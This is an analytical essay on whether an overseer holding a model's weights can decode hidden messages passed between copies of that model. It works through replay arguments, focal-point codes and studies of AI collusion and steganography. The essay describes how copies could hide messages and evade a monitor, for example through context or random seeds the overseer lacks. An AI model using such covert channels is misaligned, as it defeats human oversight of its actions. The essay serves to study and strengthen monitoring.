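# Whether an overseer who holds a model's weights can decode hidden messages between its copies

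## Copies of one model, the messages between them and the overseer

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text. Developers train it once and can then run as many copies as their hardware allows, so a company may have many copies work on different parts of the same job and send each other messages in ordinary English. Such a message normally means what it appears to mean, but it can also carry a second message that only the intended recipient can recover. The overseer, the person or system responsible for the copies, would want to find and read that second message. An overseer who has the model can run a duplicate of the recipient at will, which few censors or codebreakers have ever been able to do. How much the duplicate helps depends on how a language model produces text and on what keeps a code secret.

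### From weights and context to the next word

A language model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes for every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts typical vocabularies at ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens and treats the whole model as a probability distribution over sequences. For a sequence of three tokens the distribution is

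P(w₁, w₂, w₃) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂),

where the bar means "given", and longer sequences add one factor per token.

The model's weights and its context determine these probabilities. The weights are the numbers that are adjusted during training and stay fixed afterward. Aboulalaâ estimates that current models have between a billion and a trillion of them. A copy is one running instance of the model, with the same weights as every other copy but its own context. The context is everything the copy has received or written so far: its instructions, messages from people or other copies, the results of database searches and other tools, and its own earlier text, including any reasoning it wrote before answering.

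*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents vary from run to run, works through a single step with a toy model. A customer-support agent has the context "refund order please" and four candidates for its next token. The model condenses the context into two numbers, (1.0, 0.5), where a real model would use thousands. The weights contain a fixed pair of numbers for each candidate, and the candidate's score measures how well its pair lines up with the context's pair. The pair for looking up the order is (2.0, 1.0), so its score is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The softmax formula then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total to give probabilities that add up to one. In the table, context A is Hydari and Iqbal's example, and context B is an invented one that the same weights condense to (−0.5, 1.0).

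| Candidate | Score in A | Probability in A | Score in B | Probability in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.637 | 0.0 | 0.170 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.202 | 0.1 | 0.188 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.142 | 0.75 | 0.361 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.019 | 0.5 | 0.281 |

The weights are identical in both halves of the table, but the candidates rank differently. Two copies of one model can likewise behave differently because the weights map contexts to probabilities, and the copies have different contexts.

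A program then uses these probabilities to choose a token. It can take the most probable one, but more often it samples by laying the probabilities end to end along the line from 0 to 1, drawing a random number between 0 and 1, and taking the candidate whose stretch contains that number. In context A, looking up the order occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.637 and escalation the stretch from there to 0.839, so a draw of 0.70 selects escalation. In context B, the same draw selects a request for clarification. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. Halving it in context A raises the probability of a lookup from 0.637 to 0.869. The chosen token then joins the context and the process repeats, so one different token early in a message can change everything after it.

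The random numbers usually come from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic program whose output depends on a starting value, the seed. Hydari and Iqbal therefore describe a copy's text as a fixed function of the weights, the context and the generator's state, provided the software and its settings are also the same. Two copies are certain to write the same text only if all of these match. On real hardware, small numerical errors in computing the scores can lead to a different token even when the seeds are identical, as *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying model outputs, points out.

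### The prisoners' problem

Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of twenty tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but many of the sensible ones say the same thing in different words. A writer can therefore encode information in the choice among equivalent sentences without changing the meaning for an ordinary reader.

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. Gustavus Simmons, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, introduced its standard setting, the prisoners' problem, in a 1984 paper. Two accomplices in widely separated cells can communicate only through couriers who work for the warden. The warden allows their letters as long as he can read all of them and sees nothing suspicious. He agrees to this because he hopes to pass off a forged or altered letter as genuine. To plan an escape,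 the prisoners must hide their plan in letters that the warden reads, and they need a way to tell real letters from forgeries.

With language models, the sender is the copy that hides a message, the receiver is the copy meant to recover it, and the overseer plays the warden's role. The cover text is the ordinary-looking text that carries the hidden message. Simmons's warden could read every letter but had no identical copy of the receiving prisoner to test them on, whereas an overseer who holds the model's weights can run another copy of the receiver.

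Encryption makes a message unreadable but leaves it in plain view, whereas steganography hides the fact that there is a message and fails as soon as somebody notices it, as the cryptographer Christian Cachin points out in Quanta Magazine's *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media*. A sender can also encrypt a message and then hide the result. An overseer who finds such a message still cannot read it without the key that the sender and receiver share.

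### What has to be secret

The idea that a code's security should depend only on its key comes from military practice. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for an army cipher. The second was that the system should need no secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without harm. He meant the tables, code books and machines, not the key. Many officers carry this equipment, so it is at risk in every engagement, while correspondents can replace a key. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, states the modern version, that a system's security must lie only in the choice of its keys and designers should regard the rest as public knowledge.

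In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon built a mathematical theory on the assumption that the eavesdropper knows the system in use. He dealt only with messages whose existence is open and set hidden messages aside as "primarily a psychological problem", but his account of what each party knows applies to decoding both kinds. A system with only one possible key has no secrecy, because the intended reader and the eavesdropper have the same information. When several keys are possible, the intended reader knows which one is in use, while the eavesdropper knows only how likely each one is. Shannon answered the objection that an eavesdropper may not know the system by treating that uncertainty as part of the key, with a probability for each system the correspondents might be using.

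A message can sometimes be decoded without the key. Kerckhoffs tells of a French minister of war who received a dispatch in cipher on a Sunday, when the official in charge of ciphers was away. The minister asked a staff officer to try it without the key, and the officer deciphered it within hours.

### The invoice example

The example used throughout is a company that runs two copies of one model in its accounts department. One copy, the reviewer, checks incoming invoices, and the other, the payer, schedules payments. The messages between them are supposed to report only that a check is finished. But the reviewer also tells the payer which of four verdicts it reached on each invoice, by choosing among four wordings that any reader would take as equivalent. Four possible verdicts amount to two bits of information. The table shows one code that the copies might use.

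| Wording | Hidden verdict |
|---|---|
| "I have checked invoice 1182." | In order |
| "My check of invoice 1182 is complete." | Wrong amount |
| "Invoice 1182: check finished." | Duplicate |
| "I am done checking invoice 1182." | Suspected fraud |

In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons (1985) described a channel in which the sender conveys one additional bit by choosing between two equivalent forms of an open message.

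There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the four verdicts to the four wordings. Suppose the overseer knows the wordings and the verdicts but considers all 24 assignments equally likely, and it reads "My check of invoice 1182 is complete." In six of the assignments this wording means that the invoice is in order, in six that the amount is wrong, and likewise for the other two verdicts. The message therefore doesn't change the overseer's estimate of the verdict, which is Shannon's definition of perfect secrecy.

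That protection covers only one message. If the copies reuse the same assignment, the overseer can fill in a row of its table each time it learns an invoice's true state, and three different rows determine the fourth. The protection also fails if the overseer can work out the assignment beforehand. This might happen with a Schelling encoding, a code that the copies never agreed on and that each uses because it expects the other to choose it. If the weights make one assignment the obvious choice for every copy in every context, there is only one possible key.

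### What the overseer holds and what it wants

"Access to the model" can refer to several things, and an overseer may have some without the others. The weights are one large file that does not change from one invoice to the next. Each copy has its own context, which grows with every step. The reviewer's context contains the invoice and perhaps the supplier's past correspondence, and the payer's contains the payment ledger. A log of the messages between the two copies is only a small part of either context. An overseer may also have the random numbers that each copy used, either because it recorded them or because it kept the seed and can generate them again. Random numbers that the overseer has not recorded and cannot regenerate are private randomness.

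An overseer may also want to detect a hidden message, which means establishing that it exists, or to decode it, which means recovering what it says. Success at detection does not guarantee success at decoding, but detection can matter even when decoding fails. Kerckhoffs recalls that when the Earl of Somerset was tried for poisoning in seventeenth-century England, Francis Bacon treated the earl's habit of writing to his friends in cipher as a serious point against him. In the accounts department, good evidence that the wordings carry a hidden message would be reason enough to suspend both copies, whatever the verdicts were.

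The overseer may also want to know what the receiver will do, which is a different matter from what the message says. The payer might recover the verdict "duplicate" and schedule the payment anyway, because its ledger shows that the company cancelled the earlier invoice. An overseer who had decoded the message correctly would then predict the wrong action. Conversely, an overseer might run a duplicate of the payer on the message, see that it withholds payment, and still be unable to tell whether the verdict was "duplicate" or "suspected fraud". For someone whose job is to prevent bad payments, the prediction may be worth more than the verdict. (The sender and the receiver can also be the same copy at different moments, as in encoded reasoning, where a model's written reasoning has an apparent meaning different from the one it uses.)

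### Two opposed intuitions

One common reaction is that the overseer can run the receiver. The payer has had no separate training in codes, so it turns "My check of invoice 1182 is complete" into a verdict by processing its context with the weights, which the overseer also has. The overseer can therefore perform a replay, which means running the same weights on a recorded context to reproduce what the copy would do. On this view, the two copies are like Shannon's correspondents with a single key, and the overseer can read whatever the payer can read.

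An overseer who holds the weights may still be unable to decode a message, because the overseer has not seen what the receiver has seen. Kerckhoffs wanted a cipher to stay secure even after an enemy captured its machines, and a set of weights resembles a captured machine. Suppose that both copies have read a delivery note that is missing from the overseer's records, and that something in the note determines which of the 24 assignments they use. The overseer can run the payer's weights on the message any number of times, but without the note, this duplicate has no better basis than the overseer for choosing among the assignments.

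The disagreement depends on the difference between knowing how an agent decides and knowing what it has seen, which are easy to confuse. The weights let an overseer find out how the agent would decide in any context the overseer gives the model, but the overseer needs records to know what the agent has seen. Whether the overseer can decode a message between copies therefore depends on whether it has recorded, or can reconstruct, every observation and random number the receiver uses to interpret the message.

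## Why weights plus context are enough to reproduce the receiver

Artem Karpov (artkpv on the forum LessWrong) argued informally for replay in a discussion of what should count as steganography. One of his examples was a loan-assessment model that had learned to write more negatively about English applicants. Karpov did not think such hints very dangerous, because a monitor can run the same model on the same prompt, together with the suspect text, and "get the secret". He made an exception for readers with a private key or an undisclosed decoding function, possibly one hidden in the weights. In a formal version of the argument, a decoding function hidden in the weights does not stop an overseer who holds those weights, and a private key does so only if it is missing from the overseer's record of the context.

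### The receiver as a function

When a message m reaches the receiver, the receiver already has a context c. The software adds m to c, runs the weights θ on the result and draws a random number each time it has to choose a token. Let r stand for the whole list of draws made after the message arrives, the fresh sampling noise. The receiver's response y, including any reasoning it writes before acting, is then

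y = g(θ, c, m, r),

where g is the software that runs the model, with its settings. In the accounts department, m might be "My check of invoice 1182 is complete", and y might be a note that the amount looks wrong, followed by a hold on the payment.

An overseer who has θ, c and m lacks only r, and does not need it to imitate the receiver. The overseer draws its own random numbers r′ in the same way and computes y′ = g(θ, c, m, r′). Since r′ has the same distribution as r and everything else is identical, for any possible response a

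P(y′ = a) = P(g(θ, c, m, r′) = a) = P(g(θ, c, m, r) = a) = P(y = a).

The overseer samples from exactly the distribution that produced the receiver's response, which completes the proof. The proof holds however complicated the code is and whether or not anybody understands it. Hiding the decoding function in the weights therefore doesn't help, because the overseer can run the function without finding it.

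The result also covers decoding. If the payer's responses reveal the correct verdict 70 percent of the time, so do the duplicate's.

### Random numbers drawn after the message arrives

The duplicate and the real payer can respond differently to the same message because their random sampling draws differ. Suppose that in 70 percent of runs the payer writes "wrong amount" in its reasoning and holds the payment, and in the other 30 percent it treats the message as routine and pays. A single replay then matches the real payer's action with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Even after thousands of replays, the overseer's best prediction is "hold", which is right 70 percent of the time.

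The overseer is better placed than the payer to recover the verdict, though, because the payer responds only once, while the overseer can run the duplicate 25 times and take the majority reading. That reading will be "wrong amount" in about 98 percent of such sets of 25 runs.

Fresh noise cannot protect the message because the reviewer wrote the message before the draws took place. A key is useful to the receiver because the sender encoded the message with that key, and the reviewer could not have fitted its wording to numbers that did not yet exist. Put formally, r is independent of the hidden verdict for anyone who already has c and m, so learning r would not improve anyone's estimate of the verdict. Any decoding method that uses r has a success rate that is an average over the possible values of r, and at least one fixed value must do as well as the average. The overseer could use that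 value every time. (If the sender could predict the receiver's draws, they would not be fresh, and the overseer would have to treat them as part of c.)

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) examines how fresh randomness affects the prediction of an action. Alice can analyse a robot that will play a game on Bob's behalf. In "mixed-strategy simulation" she learns the probability of each of the robot's actions, and in "pure-strategy simulation" she learns which action it will take. If the game is rock-paper-scissors and the robot picks each move with probability one third, knowing the probabilities doesn't help her, but knowing the move lets her win every time. Replaying the receiver with new random numbers corresponds to mixed-strategy simulation, and replaying it with the recorded ones corresponds to pure-strategy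 simulation.

In their main example, Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000. If the robot cooperates, she and Bob each gain $20,000, and if it defects, she loses the whole sum. If she learns that it cooperates with probability p, lending is worthwhile when 20p > 100(1 − p), or p > 5/6. Bob therefore has an incentive to supply a robot that cooperates just over five times in six and otherwise steals the money. Alice's expected profit is then too small to cover the cost of the analysis, and in the only equilibrium she refuses to lend. Similarly, an overseer who knows the payer's exact distribution of responses can still fail to predict an occasional bad payment, although the noise behind that payment hides nothing about the message.

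### Random numbers drawn earlier, and the receiver's internal state

Bob might instead choose at random among three robots, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors. Kovařík and colleagues point out that either kind of simulation then reveals the move, because Bob's random choice has already fixed the move of the robot that Alice analyses.

An overseer who has all the tokens also doesn't need the random draws that the receiver made before the message arrived, because a language model's past draws affect its later behaviour only through the tokens they selected. Suppose that the payer picked an arbitrary number that morning and wrote it in its notes. The number is now text in c, so a replay from c includes it even if the draws behind it are lost. If the overseer's records leave out the notes, however, part of c is missing, and the number is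 private randomness.

The receiver's internal state depends only on the weights θ and the tokens it has processed. Nearly all current large language models are transformers, which compute a large set of intermediate numbers for every token. The software usually stores these numbers to avoid repeating the work, but it computes them from the weights and the tokens up to that point, with no random input. If an operator deleted the stored numbers and fed the same tokens through the model again, the software would rebuild them, apart from small numerical differences between runs on real hardware.

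Some software drops the oldest tokens when the context grows too long but keeps the stored numbers for the tokens that remain. Those numbers still depend on the dropped text, so c has to include everything the copy has processed, even text that is no longer in the window.

The table shows what a replay gives the overseer when some of the inputs are missing or wrong.

| The overseer has | A replay gives |
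|---|---|
| θ, c, m and the recorded draws r | The payer's actual response |
| θ, c and m | A new draw from the payer's distribution of responses |
| θ, m and only part of c | The response of a payer that has read less |
| c and m, but different weights | Another model's response to the same text |

### What must be missing when replay fails

Suppose the payer recovers verdicts more reliably than the overseer can by any method, even though the overseer has θ, m and as much computing power as it needs. If the overseer also had all of c, it could match the payer by replay. So the overseer must lack some part of c. Call the part it has k and the missing part u.

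The missing part of the records, u, must contain information about the verdict that m and k do not. Suppose it did not. An overseer who knew how likely each possible u was could then draw a substitute u′ with the right probabilities and run the payer's weights on k, u′ and m. The verdict and the substitute would occur together exactly as often as the verdict and the real u, so the replay would be right as often as the payer. But the payer is right more often than that.

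But u need not contain anything about the invoice. For example, a delivery note can determine which code the copies use without mentioning invoice 1182. The message alone reveals nothing about the verdict, but an overseer with both the message and the note can work it out. An overseer who kept only the documents that mention invoice 1182 would discard the note it needs to decode the message.

The missing part of the context may also explain the payer's behaviour without any hidden message. If the ledger shows that the company has already paid invoice 1182, the payer knows the invoice is a duplicate whatever the reviewer writes. An overseer without the ledger might see the payer block the payment and wrongly conclude that the reviewer had told it to. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) allows for this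 by measuring a reader's gain from a message, which is how much better the reader performs a task with the message than without it. The paper defines the steganographic gap as the receiver's gain minus the gain of an outside reader who does not know the code.

A receiver might be able to decode a message that an overseer can't because it has a key, prior knowledge or more computing resources. Any key or knowledge that the receiver has must be in its weights or its context, so an overseer who holds both has it too. Rerunning the model on that context also takes roughly the same computation as the receiver's own reading of the message. An overseer with the weights θ, the full context c and the means to run the model can therefore decode the message as well as the receiver can.

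### Strategies and types

Game theory has a standard way to separate how an agent decides from what it has seen. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) analysed games in which the players do not know each other's circumstances, such as two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs or financial resources. He collected each player's private information into an information vector and called the vector's possible values the player's possible types. Each player knows its own type but generally not the others'.

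A complete strategy in such a game is a rule that gives an action for every type the player might be. *Bayesian Games*, a set of lecture notes from Brown University, writes it as sᵢ : Tᵢ → Aᵢ, a function from player i's types to its actions. One of Harsanyi's firms might have the rule "charge 12 if our unit cost is 10, and charge 9 if it is 7". A competitor with a copy of this rule would still need to know the firm's unit cost to predict the price it will charge tomorrow.

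The weights correspond to the strategy, and the context corresponds to the type. An overseer who has only the weights is in the competitor's position, because the weights were fixed before this morning's delivery note arrived and cannot reflect its contents.

The correspondence is imperfect. Harsanyi's information vector includes facts about the player's own preferences, whereas a copy's aims come partly from its weights and partly from the instructions in its context, so two copies with identical weights may have different aims. Harsanyi's main model also assumes that every player knows how likely each combination of types is. An overseer with incomplete records would need similar knowledge to guess the missing part of c. It could then improve the guess by watching what the copy does, as a competitor who sees a price of 12 can infer a unit cost of 10.

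DiGiovanni and Clifton observe in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that earlier research on agents that can read each other's programs had neglected the problems that private information causes. They note that this research had shown how such transparency can help resolve Prisoner's Dilemmas and other failures of cooperation when information is complete.

### What a valid replay requires

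The overseer needs the exact weights. Anwar and colleagues tested what happens when the weights differ, using a task that requires tracking a coin through a series of flips. They trained one version of a model normally, a second to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and a third that could also use "East" for heads and "West" for tails. They then gave reasoning written by one version to another, under the same prompts, and measured the gap between how much the text helped the receiver and how much it helped the outside reader. They scaled this gap so that 1 means the text helped the receiver but not the outside reader.

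| Version that wrote the reasoning | Version that read it | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four code words | Normal | 0.92 |
| Four code words | Two code words | 0.29 |
| Two code words | Normal | 0.70 |
| Any | The same version | About 0 |

The replay argument predicts the near-zero gap for identical versions. Both readers had the same prompts, so the experiment isolates the effect of the weights and does not test identical models with different contexts. For the accounts department, last month's version of the payer's model, or a version that has had some further training, may not be an adequate substitute.

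The context and the message also have to be exact. If a log corrects spelling or stores summaries, the duplicate gets a different message from the one the payer received. Even a perfect transcript may not be enough, because the same word can sometimes be split into tokens in more than one way. For example, the payer may have written "invoice" as two tokens, while the software would now encode it as one. Ideally, the overseer would keep the tokens themselves.

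Replaying the receiver takes modest computing power if one run is enough. A code that would take a cryptographer years to break takes no more computing power to replay than a simple one, provided the receiver can read it quickly. Rare responses require more replays. If the receiver acts on a message in only 1 percent of runs, the overseer needs about 300 replays for a 95 percent chance of seeing it happen at least once.

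The response must also show what the receiver has understood. Anwar and colleagues similarly assume that a message's effects appear within the period under examination. But the payer might acknowledge every message in the same words and use the verdicts only at the end of the month, when it schedules payments. The overseer would then have to continue the replay to the end of the month and supply the same bank notices and ledger updates that the real payer received in the meantime, because these are also inputs to g.

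The overseer could also ask a duplicate of the payer what it takes "My check of invoice 1182 is complete" to mean. Karpov suggests interrupting a model's reasoning to ask what its symbols mean, referring to an experiment in which a model used "R" and "L", apparently for right and left. By the replay argument, the duplicate will answer as the real payer would if asked the same question at the same point. But the answer may be false, and the payer may not be able to put into words whatever makes it hold the payment. The duplicate's intermediate numbers also match the payer's, but the overseer would still have to work out what they mean.

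## Codes chosen without prior agreement

The replay argument does not explain how the payer could decode the reviewer's message. Nobody gave either copy a code, and if each picked one of the 24 possible pairings of wordings and verdicts at random, they would pick the same one about 4 percent of the time. To do better, they need a Schelling encoding, the code that each expects the other to choose. But if the payer can anticipate the code, the overseer may be able to as well. When the payer and reviewer are copies of one model, it is possible to calculate whether the payer or the overseer will anticipate the code more often.

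### Focal points

Schelling encodings are named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who examined how people coordinate when they cannot communicate in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one of his games, two players win a prize only if both say heads or both say tails. The prize is the same either way, yet most people say heads and win. Similarly, two people who had to meet in Paris without having arranged a place might both go to the Eiffel Tower. Schelling called a choice that stands out in this way a focal point.

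Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, compared people who could answer a question however they liked with people who were rewarded for giving the same answer as a partner. The second group's answers matched more often, so its members were doing more than naming whatever came to mind. Mehta and her co-authors distinguished several ways people might arrive at the same answer. With primary salience, both partners say "rose" because it is the first flower each thinks of. With secondary salience, a person says "rose" because she expects it to be the first flower her partner thinks of. With Schelling salience, a person looks for a rule that singles out one answer, even if that answer is not the first to come to mind. Asked for a positive number, for example, she might choose 1 because it is the smallest.

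### Two copies and one distribution

Two copies of a model have the same weights, so if their contexts also match, each chooses its code from the same probability distribution, whereas human players have to guess how a partner thinks. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024) adds that if the copies' instructions tell them they are identical, whatever is in the weights can count as common knowledge, meaning that each copy knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

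Let pᵢ be the probability that a copy chooses code i, after any reasoning it does about what the other copy will choose. If the copies draw independently, both choose code i with probability pᵢ × pᵢ, so the probability that they choose the same code is

P(agree) = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + … = Σpᵢ².

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) calls this the self-agreement rate. The rate equals 1 only if the model always makes the same choice in that context.

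The overseer can estimate p by running the model many times on the sender's context and counting how often it chooses each code. It then tries the most common one. Since the sender's actual choice was one more draw from p, this guess is right with probability max p, the largest of the pᵢ. And max p is never smaller than the copies' chance of agreeing:

Σpᵢ² = Σ(pᵢ × pᵢ) ≤ Σ(pᵢ × max p) = max p.

The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1. The two sides are equal only if all the codes the model ever chooses are equally likely.

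Suppose there are four possible codes, which each copy chooses with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The copies agree with probability 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. An overseer who tries only the most common code succeeds 40 percent of the time, and one who tries the two most common succeeds 70 percent of the time. The receiver does worse because it chooses a code at random with the same probabilities as the sender, whereas the overseer always starts with the most common code. If the overseer ran the model only once and used whatever code came out, it would succeed 30 percent of the time, as often as the receiver. About 200 runs would give it a 95 percent chance of identifying the most common code. If it mistook the second most common code for the most common, it would still do as well as the receiver.

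The copies cannot gain an advantage over the overseer by reasoning more about each other's choices. If each concludes that it should choose the most common code, that code becomes even more common. In the extreme case, the copies always choose the same code, and the overseer's first guess is always right.

These are average success rates, however, and the overseer may miss some messages that the receiver can read. In the example, both copies choose the most common code in 16 percent of attempts and agree on one of the other codes in another 14 percent. In those 14 percent, the receiver can read the message but the overseer's first guess is wrong. Still, the guess is more reliable for messages the receiver can read than for messages in general. When the copies agree, they have chosen the most common code 53 percent of the time (0.16/0.30) and one of the two most common codes 83 percent of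 the time (0.25/0.30).

The reviewer and the payer will rarely have identical contexts, since they do different jobs. If the payer chooses from a different distribution q, the copies agree with probability Σpᵢqᵢ, which is also at most max p, for the same reason as before. The overseer therefore keeps its advantage even when the contexts differ, but it must know the sender's distribution p.

### When the choice depends on something the overseer has not seen

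Now suppose that both copies have read a delivery note that affects which code they choose, and that the overseer has not read it. There are four equally likely kinds of note, and each assigns the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to the four codes in a different order, so that every code is the most likely under one kind of note. The copies still agree 30 percent of the time, because they are still drawing from the same distribution. The overseer has to average over the four kinds of note, which gives every code a probability of 25 percent.

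In general, if the unseen note is n with probability P(n), and the copies then choose code i with probability pᵢ(n), the two success rates are

copies: Σₙ P(n) Σᵢ pᵢ(n)²  overseer: maxᵢ Σₙ P(n) pᵢ(n).

The copies have read a particular note, but the overseer doesn't know which one, so it has to average over the possible notes before choosing its best guess. The more the note influences the choice of code, the greater the copies' advantage.

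| Situation | Copies agree | Overseer, one guess | Overseer, two guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer has the whole context | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Unseen note reorders the four probabilities | 30% | 25% | 50% |
| Unseen note makes one of the four codes 97% likely | 94% | 25% | 50% |

In the earlier invoice example, the note determines which of 24 equally likely pairings the copies use, so they always agree, while the overseer's first guess is right about 4 percent of the time. The note helps the copies only if both have read it. If only the reviewer had read it, the payer would be no more likely than the overseer to guess the pairing.

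The missing context can be as minor as the order of two options in a list. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models play matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The models chose between two letters, and the prompts varied which letter came first. In the version with equal incentives for both letters, models playing the role that wins by matching nearly always chose the letter listed first. Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 replies, and the three commercial models in 348 to 355 out of 360. Pooling the prompts hid this pattern, so the models appeared to split their choices evenly.

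An overseer who knew the game but not the order of the options would have been right about half the time. With the exact prompt, the overseer would have been right at least 96 percent of the time, and two copies with that prompt would have matched at least 93 percent of the time. Foster also asked the models to choose an option with a stated probability. None did so reliably on its own, but they came much closer to the stated probability with an outside source of random numbers. Private random numbers do not help copies choose the same code, however. If two copies each chose between two codes by an independent coin toss, they would agree half the time, and the overseer would also guess right half the time.

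### Repeated attempts

If the payer can signal that it failed to decode a message, for example by asking the reviewer to send it again, the copies can try more than once. Suppose that on each attempt both copies independently choose one of four codes, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The probability that they choose the same code at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.7³, or 66 percent. An overseer who tries the most likely code on each message is right at least once with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 78 percent.

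The copies can do better if the reviewer keeps using one code while the payer tries codes from most to least common. The payer then finds the right code within two attempts 70 percent of the time and within three attempts 90 percent. The overseer has the same success rates with two and three guesses. No receiver can do better without extra information, because for any number of guesses, the most common codes have the highest total probability.

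Once a code has worked, the copies can keep using it, so a 30 percent chance of agreement on one message may become near certainty over a long exchange. A long exchange may also help the overseer. If its records include the copies' notes, it may be able to find out from them which code worked. If it has only the messages, it gains more text in the same code on which to test its guesses. But if the payer reports its failures through a channel that the overseer does not record, the copies share context that the overseer lacks, and they might settle on a code that the overseer considers unlikely.

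### How often copies agree

Ballestero and colleagues measured self-agreement directly in 16 models. They asked each model 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour, and repeated each question 50 times. In one condition the models could give any valid answer, and in another they would be rewarded only for matching another model's answer. They also put the questions to 301 people, divided among these two conditions and a third that rewarded different answers.

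| Pair | Any valid answer | Rewarded for matching |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% |

An agreement rate also limits how often an overseer could guess correctly. The sum Σpᵢ² includes (max p)², so the probability of the most common answer, max p, is at most the square root of the agreement rate. It is also at least the agreement rate itself. If copies agree 72 percent of the time on average, an overseer who tried each model's most common answer would be right between 72 and 85 percent of the time. Agreement rates in the matching condition ranged from 39 percent for DeepSeek-8B to 92 percent for Gemma3-27B.

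Copies did not seem to gain much from knowing they were copies. When Ballestero and colleagues told the models that the other player was an identical copy, agreement in the matching condition rose by only 1.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Agreement appears to come mainly from the shared distribution.

The overseer has to sample the model under the same conditions as the sender, though. The models answered 1 in only 5.8 percent of responses when they could name any positive number, making it their fourth most common answer, but in 78.8 percent when they were trying to match. An overseer who only asked a duplicate to name a number would therefore have wrongly predicted what it would choose as a sender.

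Human intuition can also be a poor guide to a model's focal points. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. Asked to guess a partner's choice, people mostly chose 2000, the start of a new millennium, whereas many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list. An overseer who guessed 2000 would have predicted those models' choices less accurately than one who had run them.

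Aharon and colleagues asked each model every question 90 times, 30 times in each of three random orders of the options. They estimated the probability that two answers match and multiplied it by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1. On a question with five options, a score of 2.5 means two answers match half the time. The table gives average scores.

| City and task | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
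|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, any option | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, try to match | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, any option | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, try to match | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The Llama column pools three models and the Qwen column two, so the scores measure agreement within a family of similar models, not between exact copies. The scores also average over the order of the options, so they may understate how often copies with the same prompt would agree. Trying to match raised agreement much more among people than among the models, which suggests that much of the models' agreement comes from shared tendencies.

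More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then picked the first option in the list, which does not help it match a partner who saw the list in a different order. Changing the instructions had a larger effect. One Nottingham question asked for a choice among five times of the week, and the models normally split between two of them. When the prompt told them to choose based on what people from Nottingham would like to do, nearly all chose Saturday night and the score rose to 4.74 out of 5. A single added instruction can therefore make a divided choice nearly certain, and an overseer whose records omit that instruction would sample from the wrong distribution.

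Settling on a code is much harder than naming a city or a year. Motwani and colleagues told one copy of GPT-4, a model from 2023, that it would encode messages and another that it would decode them, and asked each to choose a scheme without communicating. For simple schemes, the copies agreed 40 percent of the time at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token, and 56 percent at temperature 1. For complex schemes with several steps, they agreed 20 percent of the time at temperature 0 and 16 percent at temperature 1.

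The low rates at temperature 0 probably reflect the different wording of the encoder's and decoder's prompts more than any randomness, since two copies with the same prompt should give nearly identical answers at that temperature. An overseer who ran GPT-4 on the encoder's prompt at temperature 0 should have recovered the encoder's scheme almost every time, while the decoder found it only one time in five. Today's models may agree more often than GPT-4 did, but a reviewer and a payer would still have different prompts.

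Newer models still have this difficulty. *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Rippin, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) found that they often agreed on a broad family of schemes but rarely on every detail at the first attempt. Small disagreements add up when every detail has to match. Suppose a scheme has five independent details, and for each the model chooses one option 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent of the time. Two copies agree on any one detail with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but on all five with probability 0.68⁵, or about 15 percent. An overseer who guesses the more common option each time gets all five right with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Adding more details lowers both probabilities, but the copies' chance of agreeing falls faster.

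### Recognising the right code

All these comparisons assume that the two copies' random draws are independent, given everything in the overseer's records. If the copies had identical contexts and the same seed, they would always choose the same code, but an overseer without the seed would still be right only 40 percent of the time in the four-code example. The seed would have the same effect as the unseen delivery note. A key that both copies could reproduce from their training would not give them this advantage, because the overseer's duplicate could reproduce it too.

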